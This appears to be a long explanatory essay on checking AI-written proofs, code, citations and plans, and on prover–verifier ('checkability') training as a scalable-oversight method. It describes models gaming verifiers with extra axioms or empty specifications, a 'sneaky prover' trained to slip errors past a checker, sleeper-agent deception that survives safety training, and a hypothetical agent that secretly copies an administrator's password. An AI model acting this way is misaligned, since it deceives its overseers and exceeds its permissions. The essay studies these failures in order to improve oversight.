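Tests miss errors like this one fairly often. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. Of these 1,640 programs, 1,519 passed the original tests but only 1,270 passed an extended set. At least 249 of the programs that passed the original tests, about one in six, therefore failed the extended ones.

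### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs as well as programs. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which relates mathematical statements to types and proofs to programs (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). A type describes what a piece of data must contain.

A proof that 6 is even consists of a number $k$ and evidence that $k+k=6$, so 3 works and 4 doesn't. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even is a program that takes any two proofs of evenness, with numbers $k$ and $m$, and returns $k+m$ with evidence that $(k+m)+(k+m)$ equals $(k+k)+(m+m)$.

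Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, checks that each proof has the expected type. Everything outside the kernel, including automatic search tools and AI models, only proposes proofs. A faulty search tool or a deceptive model can waste computing time, but it can't get a false statement accepted as long as the kernel works correctly and nobody adds new assumptions. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on AI-written verified code, Tegmark (2025) said the checking program is about 300 lines of Python.

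A model that can add axioms can easily cheat by assuming what it was asked to prove. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, therefore accept a proof only if the theorem statement and the machine-generated code around it match the original byte for byte and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then check every accepted proof again from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

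The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a formal-verification expert, published a Lean proof, found with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. His proof claimed that a counterexample exists but did not name one. While examining objections, Kumar found that the same method made Lean accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), the kernel had skipped a check on certain parameters of nested data types, and Lean's developers released a fix on the day they received the report.

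Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that people can check the same proof with more than one version. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

### Proofs have become easier to get

In 2025, the proof was usually the hard part of producing a verified program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that language models produced verified programs for 82.2% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reports filling in the missing proof hints for 725 of 782 Dafny programs (92.7%). In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), only 31.4% of 2,727 model-written C functions passed the verifier.

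Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, separated the steps. They collected 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a description, a specification, correct code and a proof. GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models they tested, with one attempt at each task:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% |
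| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.76% |

On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten, with the verifier's error messages guiding each round.

By October 2026 Serbanuta and colleagues had translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. It was allowed up to 40 submissions per theorem and could run Lean as often as it liked between them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, which came from single attempts, and the researchers were testing their own tool. But they reran the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and Opus 5.5 proved all but one.

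### When the proof is about the wrong statement

People still have to confirm that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, as with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As proofs get easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the statements.

One of Xie and colleagues' problems asks for the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Their specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8. They found the error by running specifications on outputs they knew were wrong. The method exposed 60 specifications that were too weak, even though people had already reviewed them. It covered 85% of the benchmark, since some specifications can't be turned into runnable programs.

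Reading a specification can be nearly as much work as reading the code. In this benchmark, the median specification has 26 lines, the median program 33 and the median proof 94. The verifier checks the proof so that people don't have to read it, but they still have to judge the specification.

To check that their restated specifications meant the same as the originals, Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of the 1,007 against outputs known to be right or wrong. An AI agent reviewed most of the rest, but it looked at only 20 from each of two groups totalling 178 specifications. None of these checks revealed a mistake, but 138 specifications had no individual check.

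The problem is worse when a model writes the specification as well as the program. Vempaty and colleagues' 1,640 HumanEval programs came from a published method in which the model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result, so the verifier had proved little more than that the code runs without certain kinds of error. At least 355 of the accepted programs failed the extended tests. The model was copying the method's example prompt, which contained no such condition either.

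Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 failed on the part of VeriContest from the website LeetCode. Some of these failures may come from faulty translation or faulty tests instead of weak specifications. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification, so most had correct code but a specification that didn't fully match the task.

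Training could make this worse. If a model is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, and it also writes the specification, it can get the reward most quickly by writing an empty specification. Tegmark proposes that a person write the specification and the AI supply the code and the proof.

### Certificates and proof-carrying output

A proof that a program is correct covers every input in advance. An algorithm can instead return evidence with each answer, such as the Bézout coefficients for a greatest common divisor.

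Suppose an organiser uses an algorithm to seat guests at two tables so that no two rivals sit together. If this is possible, the algorithm returns a seating plan, and the organiser checks each pair of rivals against it. If it's impossible, the algorithm returns a loop of rivals with an odd number of people, such as Ana, Ben and Carla, who are all rivals of one another. People around the loop would have to alternate between tables, which can't work with an odd number. The plan and the loop are both short certificates that the organiser can check. If the organiser's list leaves out a rivalry, though, a valid plan may still seat two rivals together.

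Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend this idea to decisions governed by rules, under the name proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule $\varphi$ that a computer can always evaluate. For a signed input $x$ and an AI's output $y$,

$$(x,y)\text{ is }\varphi\text{-compliant}\iff \varphi(x,y)=1$$

Suppose the rule is a 20% tax on income above 10,000. For a signed income of 50,000, the output 8,000 is compliant and 7,000 isn't. The procedure is:

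1. The AI returns its output with a machine-checkable proof that the rule holds.
2. An independent validator checks the proof.
3. The user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, output, proof, validator version and time on a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards.
4. The user acts on the output, and reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

A commitment fixes the data without disclosing it. The ledger prevents anyone from later denying which output they relied on or when, which a proof can't do. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, autonomous vehicle behaviour and recommendation transparency.

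The method does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs or the correctness of the rule itself. If the taxpayer above had another 15,000 of income that was missing from the signed figures, the correct tax would be 11,000, but 8,000 would still be compliant with those figures. The method suits fields where an authority has already written precise rules and someone else can vouch for the data.

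### Quotations and citations

Most factual claims have no formal specification, so they are usually supported by citing a source. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a 280-billion-parameter model called GopherCite to give an exact quotation with each answer. When the model wrote a quotation, the software allowed only words that continued a passage in the retrieved document, so the model couldn't invent one. Without that constraint, about 75% of an early version's quotations were exact.

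People judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to support it. Answers met both criteria for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

An exact quotation can still mislead. A model might claim that a drug is safe for children and quote "no serious side effects occurred" from a trial that included only adults. The source can also be wrong. On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, GopherCite quoted support for false answers, and Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

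Systems that search the web and write long reports usually give links instead of quotations, so the reader has to find the relevant passage. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on whether each link works, whether the page is about the right topic, and whether it supports the specific claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
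|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed live and on topic, so a reader who only checked whether a few of them looked relevant would not notice the difference.

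The exact percentages depend on the method. Another language model made the judgements, after the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some sources may have been checked against claims they were never meant to support. Other benchmarks give different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which OpenAI's research agent scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%.

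Quotations work well for claims that one passage can settle, but poorly for summaries, because a reader can confirm every quoted sentence and still not learn what the summary left out.

### Splitting a program for human readers

Where no formal specification exists, a person may have to read the code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, studied how to split a program into parts so that people can find and repair its faults. They judged a split by what people achieved with it:

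$$\eta(A)=\int_0^T \mathrm{eval}(A^t)\,dt$$

Here $A^t$ is the program after a person has worked on it for time $t$, and $\mathrm{eval}$ is the share of tests it passes. Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests until the person repairs it, and the limit is 60 minutes. A split that leads to a full repair after 10 minutes scores $0.2\times10+50=52$, and one that leads to a full repair after 40 minutes scores 28.

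Wen and colleagues recorded people repairing programs that had been split into parts in different ways, and asked what had helped or hindered them. They used these records as examples for language models that criticise a split, revise it and choose the best version. In a 177-hour study, thirty programmers then tried to repair faulty programs written by GPT-4. With the learned splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30.0%, and experts repaired 90%, up from 56.7%. Non-experts reached a 68% pass rate in 12 minutes instead of 40. The splits helped little on easy problems.

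One useful split of a program put two special cases of a problem about piles into separate, clearly named functions, and readers quickly noticed that a third case was missing. Mechanically turning every loop and condition into its own function helped less.

When people guessed which of two splits would be more useful, they were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-3.5 reached 62.5% after seeing the repair records. A developer who wants readable code should therefore measure how well people work with it rather than ask which version looks clearer.

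Every program in the test was faulty, so the study shows that splitting helps people repair bad code. It doesn't show whether splitting also helps them recognise correct code, which a verifier must do too.

### Tasks that resist these forms

Judgements of taste have no definite truth value, so the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues give for human checking don't cover them. A program can confirm that a poem has 14 lines and follows a rhyme scheme, but not that it is good. Readers can say which of two poems they prefer, but a model trained on those preferences learns to win approval, like the models that learned to mislead their readers.

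People can check a forecast against the outcome only after they needed to rely on it. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, since rain and sunshine are both consistent with a 70% chance of rain. They can learn more by checking the forecaster's record over many forecasts. If rain fell on only 45 of the 100 days when the forecaster gave it a 70% chance, the forecasts were overconfident. This doesn't work for rare events, such as the outcome of a new kind of war, because there is no long record to check. A reader can still check a forecast's sources and arithmetic, but a forecast can turn out badly wrong even when both are flawless.

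A program can check only some parts of a long plan. For a three-year plan to open a factory, it can confirm that the budget adds up, that no step starts before the steps it depends on, and that the design meets written safety rules. Nobody can yet check whether suppliers will deliver or customers will buy. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, all of them hold only about 36% of the time, so a reviewer could rightly approve each assumption and still see the plan fail.

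Dividing such a plan into stages lets people measure the results of each one, such as whether the test line makes usable parts, before approving the next. But a stage can look successful while creating a problem that appears only later, and some steps, such as signing a ten-year lease, are hard to reverse if a check fails.

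## What refereeing and proof checking by people show

Journals ask experts, called referees, to judge work that its author knows far better than they do. An author may have spent years on a proof or a clinical trial, while the referees usually spend a few hours or days on it, unpaid. They still have far more time and knowledge than the contractors who judged grade-school solutions in 45 seconds, so their record shows what human verifiers can do under better conditions.

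### Three proofs

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In August 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't certify the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

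Hales had meanwhile started a project to write out every step for a proof assistant. It finished in August 2014, and Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, which has 22 authors. They found errors in the original text and could repair all of them. The referees' 99% was about right, but removing the remaining doubt about this one theorem took eleven more years.

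The second case has not ended this way. The abc conjecture concerns sums $a+b=c$ of whole numbers with no common factor. It compares $c$ with the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For $5+27=32$, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, $c$ exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

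Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. Its four papers, about 500 pages in all, rest on a theory he developed that few other mathematicians could follow. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent about a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. Their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), identifies a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper and argues that no small change could fix it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.

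Pointing to a specific flaw usually makes a judge's work much easier, but here an outsider still has to learn most of the theory to decide whether the corollary follows. Direct questioning didn't settle the dispute either. The two sides disagreed about which objects in the argument could be treated as the same, so they couldn't agree on what would count as an answer.

Mathematicians can believe a mistaken proof for years, even after someone argues that its conclusion is false. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof that one kind of algebraic object can describe every shape, if shapes that deform into one another count as the same. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument that this couldn't be true. He couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, so the mistake could have been in his argument. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, believed the proof until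 2013, as he recounts in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014).

He also describes a faulty lemma in a paper of his from 1993. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake, and he found it himself about seven years later. He thinks this happened because people rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be correct.

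### Counting the errors that referees catch

To measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, which famous cases can't show, medical researchers have put mistakes into manuscripts on purpose and counted how many the reviewers found.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a fictitious manuscript to all the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave reviewers three flawed papers in turn and gave some of the reviewers a short training course after the first paper.

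| Study | Reviewers | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 on average |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 17% by reviewers who advised acceptance, 30% by those who advised revision, 39% by those who advised rejection |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 major | 2.6 on average in the first paper |

In the study by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Training made little difference in the study by Schroter and colleagues, where reviewers found an average of 2.7 and 3.0 of the nine major errors inserted in each of the two later papers.

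These figures slightly understate how well refereeing works. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found it has no strong reason to list the other eight. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of seeing any given error, and their chances were independent, all three would miss it about 36% of the time. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the real figure is probably higher. Asking one model to check a proof many times may not help for the same reason.

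The planted-error rates are better read as an upper limit on what the same reviewers would catch from an author who had practised on them. The researchers wrote the errors once and didn't revise them after seeing which ones got through, whereas a sneaky prover gets that feedback thousands of times. In OpenAI's 2024 pilot study, readers caught fewer of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions in later rounds, though the pilot's design was weak.

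The medical studies also included no sound manuscripts for comparison. A reviewer who objected to everything would have found every planted error, and the counts would not have shown the false objections. Tests with helpful and sneaky provers are better in this respect because they also measure how often the verifier accepts correct work.

### Acceptance as a social process

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, explain how mathematics could be reliable even if referees miss most errors. They argue that refereeing is only the beginning. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after they have read the proof, explained it to each other, generalised it and used the theorem elsewhere, and this process tends to expose errors. DeMillo and his colleagues doubted that formal proofs about computer programs could ever earn this kind of belief,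 because such proofs are long and dull and nobody wants to read them.

William Thurston (1994) argues in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that reliability comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from checking formal steps. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) faster than others could understand them, and within a few years most other people had left the subject. In his next field he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that field grew.

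Advocates of formal proof reply that the Kepler referees were the kind of readers this account relies on, and they gave up. A proof assistant doesn't get tired, and its users have to trust only a small kernel, which thousands of them can examine, rather than thousands of arguments, each read once by two or three people. Voevodsky became one of the best-known advocates after his own mistakes. According to a 2018 address by André Joyal, quoted in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), he hoped that machine checking would leave referees to decide only whether a result is interesting.

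DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, restate the 1979 case against this hope. They begin with definitions. Euler's formula says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. That is true of a cube, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers, and a formal proof that used the wrong definition would still have passed checking.

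They also question the reliability of the kernel. They report that when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too, because it had the same blind spot. This weakens the argument that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. One undetected contradiction in a shared library could also undermine everything built on it.

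Their last point is that a proof nobody can read gives only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". That is a serious loss for mathematicians, who want ideas they can reuse, but it matters much less to somebody who only needs to know whether the answer is right. The 1979 paper looks too pessimistic about this second use, since machines now write formal proofs that nobody has to read. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about definitions holds up better than their worry about kernels. Developers can fix a kernel bug once somebody finds it, as Lean's did in July, but there is no comparable fix for a definition that doesn't capture the intended concept.

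### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 machine-written manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families. A family can hold a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average.

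Only some of the results come with formal proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42% of the main results, DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports 300 results. These figures may be compatible, since 162 is 44% of the families and 300 is 42% of the manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

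OpenAI had set itself a higher standard than this in the summer, when it helped to formalise the proofs in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and took responsibility for their correctness.

OpenAI made the first correction on 7 October, a day after the release, when it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised fourteen more. It said that an internal audit had found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report in *Scientific American* that experts had found a significant error before the withdrawal.

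Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how many of the released results are wrong. If the model failed on 3,600 problems and whatever filter OpenAI used let 2% of those failures through, the release would contain about 72 wrong results. Lean would have rejected them, so they would all be among the roughly 210 families without a formal proof, and about a third of those families would be wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentage.

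Other readers had trouble following the papers well enough to find errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he saw did better at citing other people's work. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

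Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release and got the reply that at least one of the prominent results was "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT is weaker than the model it was judging and was not trained for this task, and nobody yet knows whether its verdict was correct. Peter Woit of Columbia University points out in L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés* that even if every proof is right, experts will need months to confirm it.

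A formal proof doesn't always help the person reading the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad argument for a true statement about the polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$. The argument factors it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the written argument would have believed a false factorisation.

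Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to one lemma in the paper, controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough, but the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem in a somewhat different way, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

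OpenAI recruited expert readers before announcing its next results on 26 October. One result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain puzzles with yes-or-no variables can't be solved much faster than by trying all the combinations. Two of the three experts examining it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, proposed the hypothesis in 1999, as Inc. Russia reports. At their group's request, OpenAI released the proof together with a Lean version. The experts will get credit for what they write about it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

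A 1,147-page proof in quantum field theory stayed private while five physicists decided whether they believed it. Some mathematicians dislike the secrecy, but the process resembles how the *Annals* refereed Hales's proof, except that Hales's preprints were public while his referees worked.

### What a training scheme copies and what it leaves out

Checkability training copies a good referee's most useful habit, looking for mistakes. It goes further than any journal because it also rewards convincing wrong work, as only the planted-error studies have done. Its written standard is narrow, since a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. A referee also asks whether the argument holds, the result is new and the author has credited earlier work.

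Prover–verifier games have nothing like reputation. People stop reading a mathematician who keeps submitting wrong proofs, but the sneaky prover starts each round from its original weights, so it has no record to lose. This is partly an advantage, because reputation also makes readers careless, as Voevodsky found, and a verifier that scores each solution without knowing who wrote it can't make that mistake. But mathematicians use reputation to decide what deserves their time, and the October release got so much attention partly because of the company behind it.

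Refereeing also goes back and forth. A referee can say that page 40 is unclear, and the author can rewrite it. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, the prover wrote one solution and received one score. The question-and-answer protocols allow some of this exchange, although in the trained versions the verifier has mostly asked vague questions.

The hardest part of human checking to copy in training is the time people have to find mistakes. Simpson's counterexample appeared seven years after the theorem, and Voevodsky found his faulty lemma while lecturing, when he had to go through the proof again. In training, a verifier's score becomes a reward within moments, so the model has already changed by the time anybody could notice a mistake. A developer could keep the accepted solutions and have later verifiers, which are harder to fool, score them again to find what the earlier ones missed. That would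 catch only the kinds of error the later verifiers had learned about. Mathematicians also find other kinds, usually when someone builds on a result and gets a contradiction, which can't happen with a set of unrelated practice problems.

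## Relying on checkability training for alignment

Alignment researchers worry about supervising AI systems that are far more capable than their supervisors and may not share their goals. This is harder than refereeing, where the work usually comes from people of similar ability who are trying to be right. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight, and some see checkability training as a partial solution.

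### The case for it

Training on people's approval stops working when people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, because the model earns reward for seeming right. Checkability training would instead reward answers that a weaker, trusted verifier accepts. People who can't judge an answer themselves would still have grounds for accepting or rejecting it that don't depend on the model's good intentions. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to courts, which publish written opinions so that others can see what supports a decision.

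The training also produces a verifier that is harder to fool and a sneaky prover that writes subtle errors on demand. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's errors to train critic models, which look for flaws in other models' work. People can plant errors by hand, but they are slower and don't improve with each round of training.

Kirchner and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues with first connecting prover–verifier games to alignment, in 2021. Their own 2024 work came from OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, which called the game "a promising candidate for a scalable oversight method". In its announcement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the method relies less on human judgements of legibility, which makes it particularly relevant to aligning superintelligent systems "without direct human oversight". Nobody had to label solutions as clear or unclear during training,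 but every solution still needed a label for whether its answer was right, and OpenAI acknowledges that the method depends on such labels.

### Questions without known answers

Alignment researchers would most like help with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a proposed safety test would catch a model that hides its abilities. In a 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the UK government's AI Security Institute said that researchers lack good training objectives for tasks without existing human labels. He considers current methods inadequate for scalable oversight "even ignoring deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training to hide other goals.

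Supporters hope that training on questions with known answers will also make a model's answers checkable on questions without them. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on many different subjects could achieve this, but they used one dataset and didn't test it. It is reasonable to hope that the prover's habits will carry over, since stating each fact before using it helps a reader in any subject. The verifier's ability to reject wrong answers may not carry over, however. If only the prover's habits do, readers will get tidy, step-by-step arguments in fields where the verifier can't detect the false ones, which could be worse than messy arguments.

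Researchers could now test whether a verifier trained in some domains is hard to fool in another. They could train a prover and a verifier on mathematics and programming, then move to chemistry without giving the verifier any chemistry labels. They would use the withheld labels to reward a new sneaky prover for fooling the verifier, and count how often it succeeded.

Kirchner and colleagues also suggest replacing the missing labels with other signals, such as whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly or how convincing its argument is. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and the sneaky prover is trained to make wrong answers convincing.

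### Provers that are stronger or try harder

The 2024 attacks used provers from one model family and a limited number of training steps, so a later model might find errors that none of these attackers found. Robustness may be hard to achieve, since a decade of work on defending image classifiers against adversarial attacks has had limited success. Kirchner and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect perfect robustness from either models or people.

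The best defense of relying on checkability training is that a user needs protection only from the system giving the answers. A developer can therefore repeat the training for each new prover and measure how many training steps it takes to fool the new verifier. But this measure may not capture the main danger. A capable model trying to deceive its users could work out what the verifier misses by reasoning, without any extra training.

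The verifier may also have to grow with the prover, since OpenAI's 2024 training became unstable when the verifier was too small for the prover. If a verifier needs at least one thousandth of the prover's training computation, a prover trained with a million times the computation of the 2024 prover would need a verifier trained with a thousand times the 2024 prover's computation. People would then need some reason to trust a verifier much stronger than the 2024 prover.

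In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that any reward function is safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter along with the model. Checkability training does this only partly, because the verifier gets new examples each round but stays the same size. A developer could instead build a series of verifiers, each strong enough to judge the next model and weak enough for the previous verifier to judge, but the 2024 experiment tested only one step of such a series.

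### Practice at deceiving

In OpenAI's main run, one network played both the helpful and sneaky provers, so the model people would use had spent about half its training practising how to fool its checker. Kirchner and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that deception they had trained into models survived later safety training.

One can reply that the researchers openly ask for the deception. Before this training, the model could already write flawed solutions on request, so the training mainly adds skill at getting them past the verifier. A developer could also use two separate networks and never release the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers for their attacks. Using separate networks throughout would take more computation, and the two might develop different styles that reveal their roles to the verifier.

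This would remove the sneaky network from use, but a developer who kept the shared network would still need to know whether the skill it learned in the sneaky role carries over to its ordinary answers. The developer could collect the helpful prover's mistakes from before and after training and test whether new readers who don't know about the roles accept more of the later ones. A rise would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that training had removed the mistakes that are easy to spot and left the harder ones.

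### Motives and side effects

A correct answer is little evidence of why a model gave it. Christiano, who is optimistic about checking, agrees that a sufficiently capable model could do well in training with very different motives, because doing well preserves its influence. If such a model passes every check, it gets the same reward as one that wants to help.

The problem is worse for an agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a database. The repair passes every test and the agent explains it clearly, but the agent also copied the administrator's password to a file of its own. The verifier can judge the repair correctly without detecting that the agent copied the password.

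The best reply is to check actions as well as answers. The company could block every command until the agent has given an argument that the verifier accepts, such as a demonstration that the command changes only one table. The agent's motives would then matter less, because it couldn't copy the password without justifying that action to the verifier. This requires security that stops the agent from acting without approval, and a verifier that can recognise harm. For most actions, nobody has correct labels. Steps that look harmless on their own can also do damage together.

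### True claims without a short argument

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. For safety, the more troubling cases are claims that something is absent, such as "this program has no hidden flaw" or "this plan has no harmful side effect". A person can show a flaw by pointing to it, but showing that none exists may require going through the whole program.

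In theory, conversation between prover and verifier helps with some of these claims. Kirchner and colleagues suggest, but haven't tried, a "mind-changing" game in which the prover argues alternately that a claim is true and that it is false, trying to move the verifier's prediction as far as possible each time.

A more practical reply is to ask for something easier to check. Websites that let strangers post comments often accept only a simple formatting language, because checking arbitrary web code for hidden attacks is hard. Similarly, a company could reject any program that came without a proof and ask the model to write a simpler one. The company would lose some good programs, and nobody knows how many valuable answers this policy would exclude in research or planning.

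### Whether developers would pay

The 2024 prover was about 20 percentage points less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. A company that accepted this drop in accuracy could lose customers to a competitor that didn't. OpenAI calls narrowing this gap an important goal for alignment research.

A translator may avoid much of the loss, and checkable answers also have commercial value. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and an engineer needs 20 minutes to judge each answer, while a more legible model is right 60% of the time and its answers take 8 minutes to judge. If the engineer judges correctly and discards the wrong answers, each right answer takes 25 minutes of review with the first model and about 13 with the second. The engineer's company then has its own reasons to prefer the legible model, but if it stopped reviewing answers, it would probably choose the more accurate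 one.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

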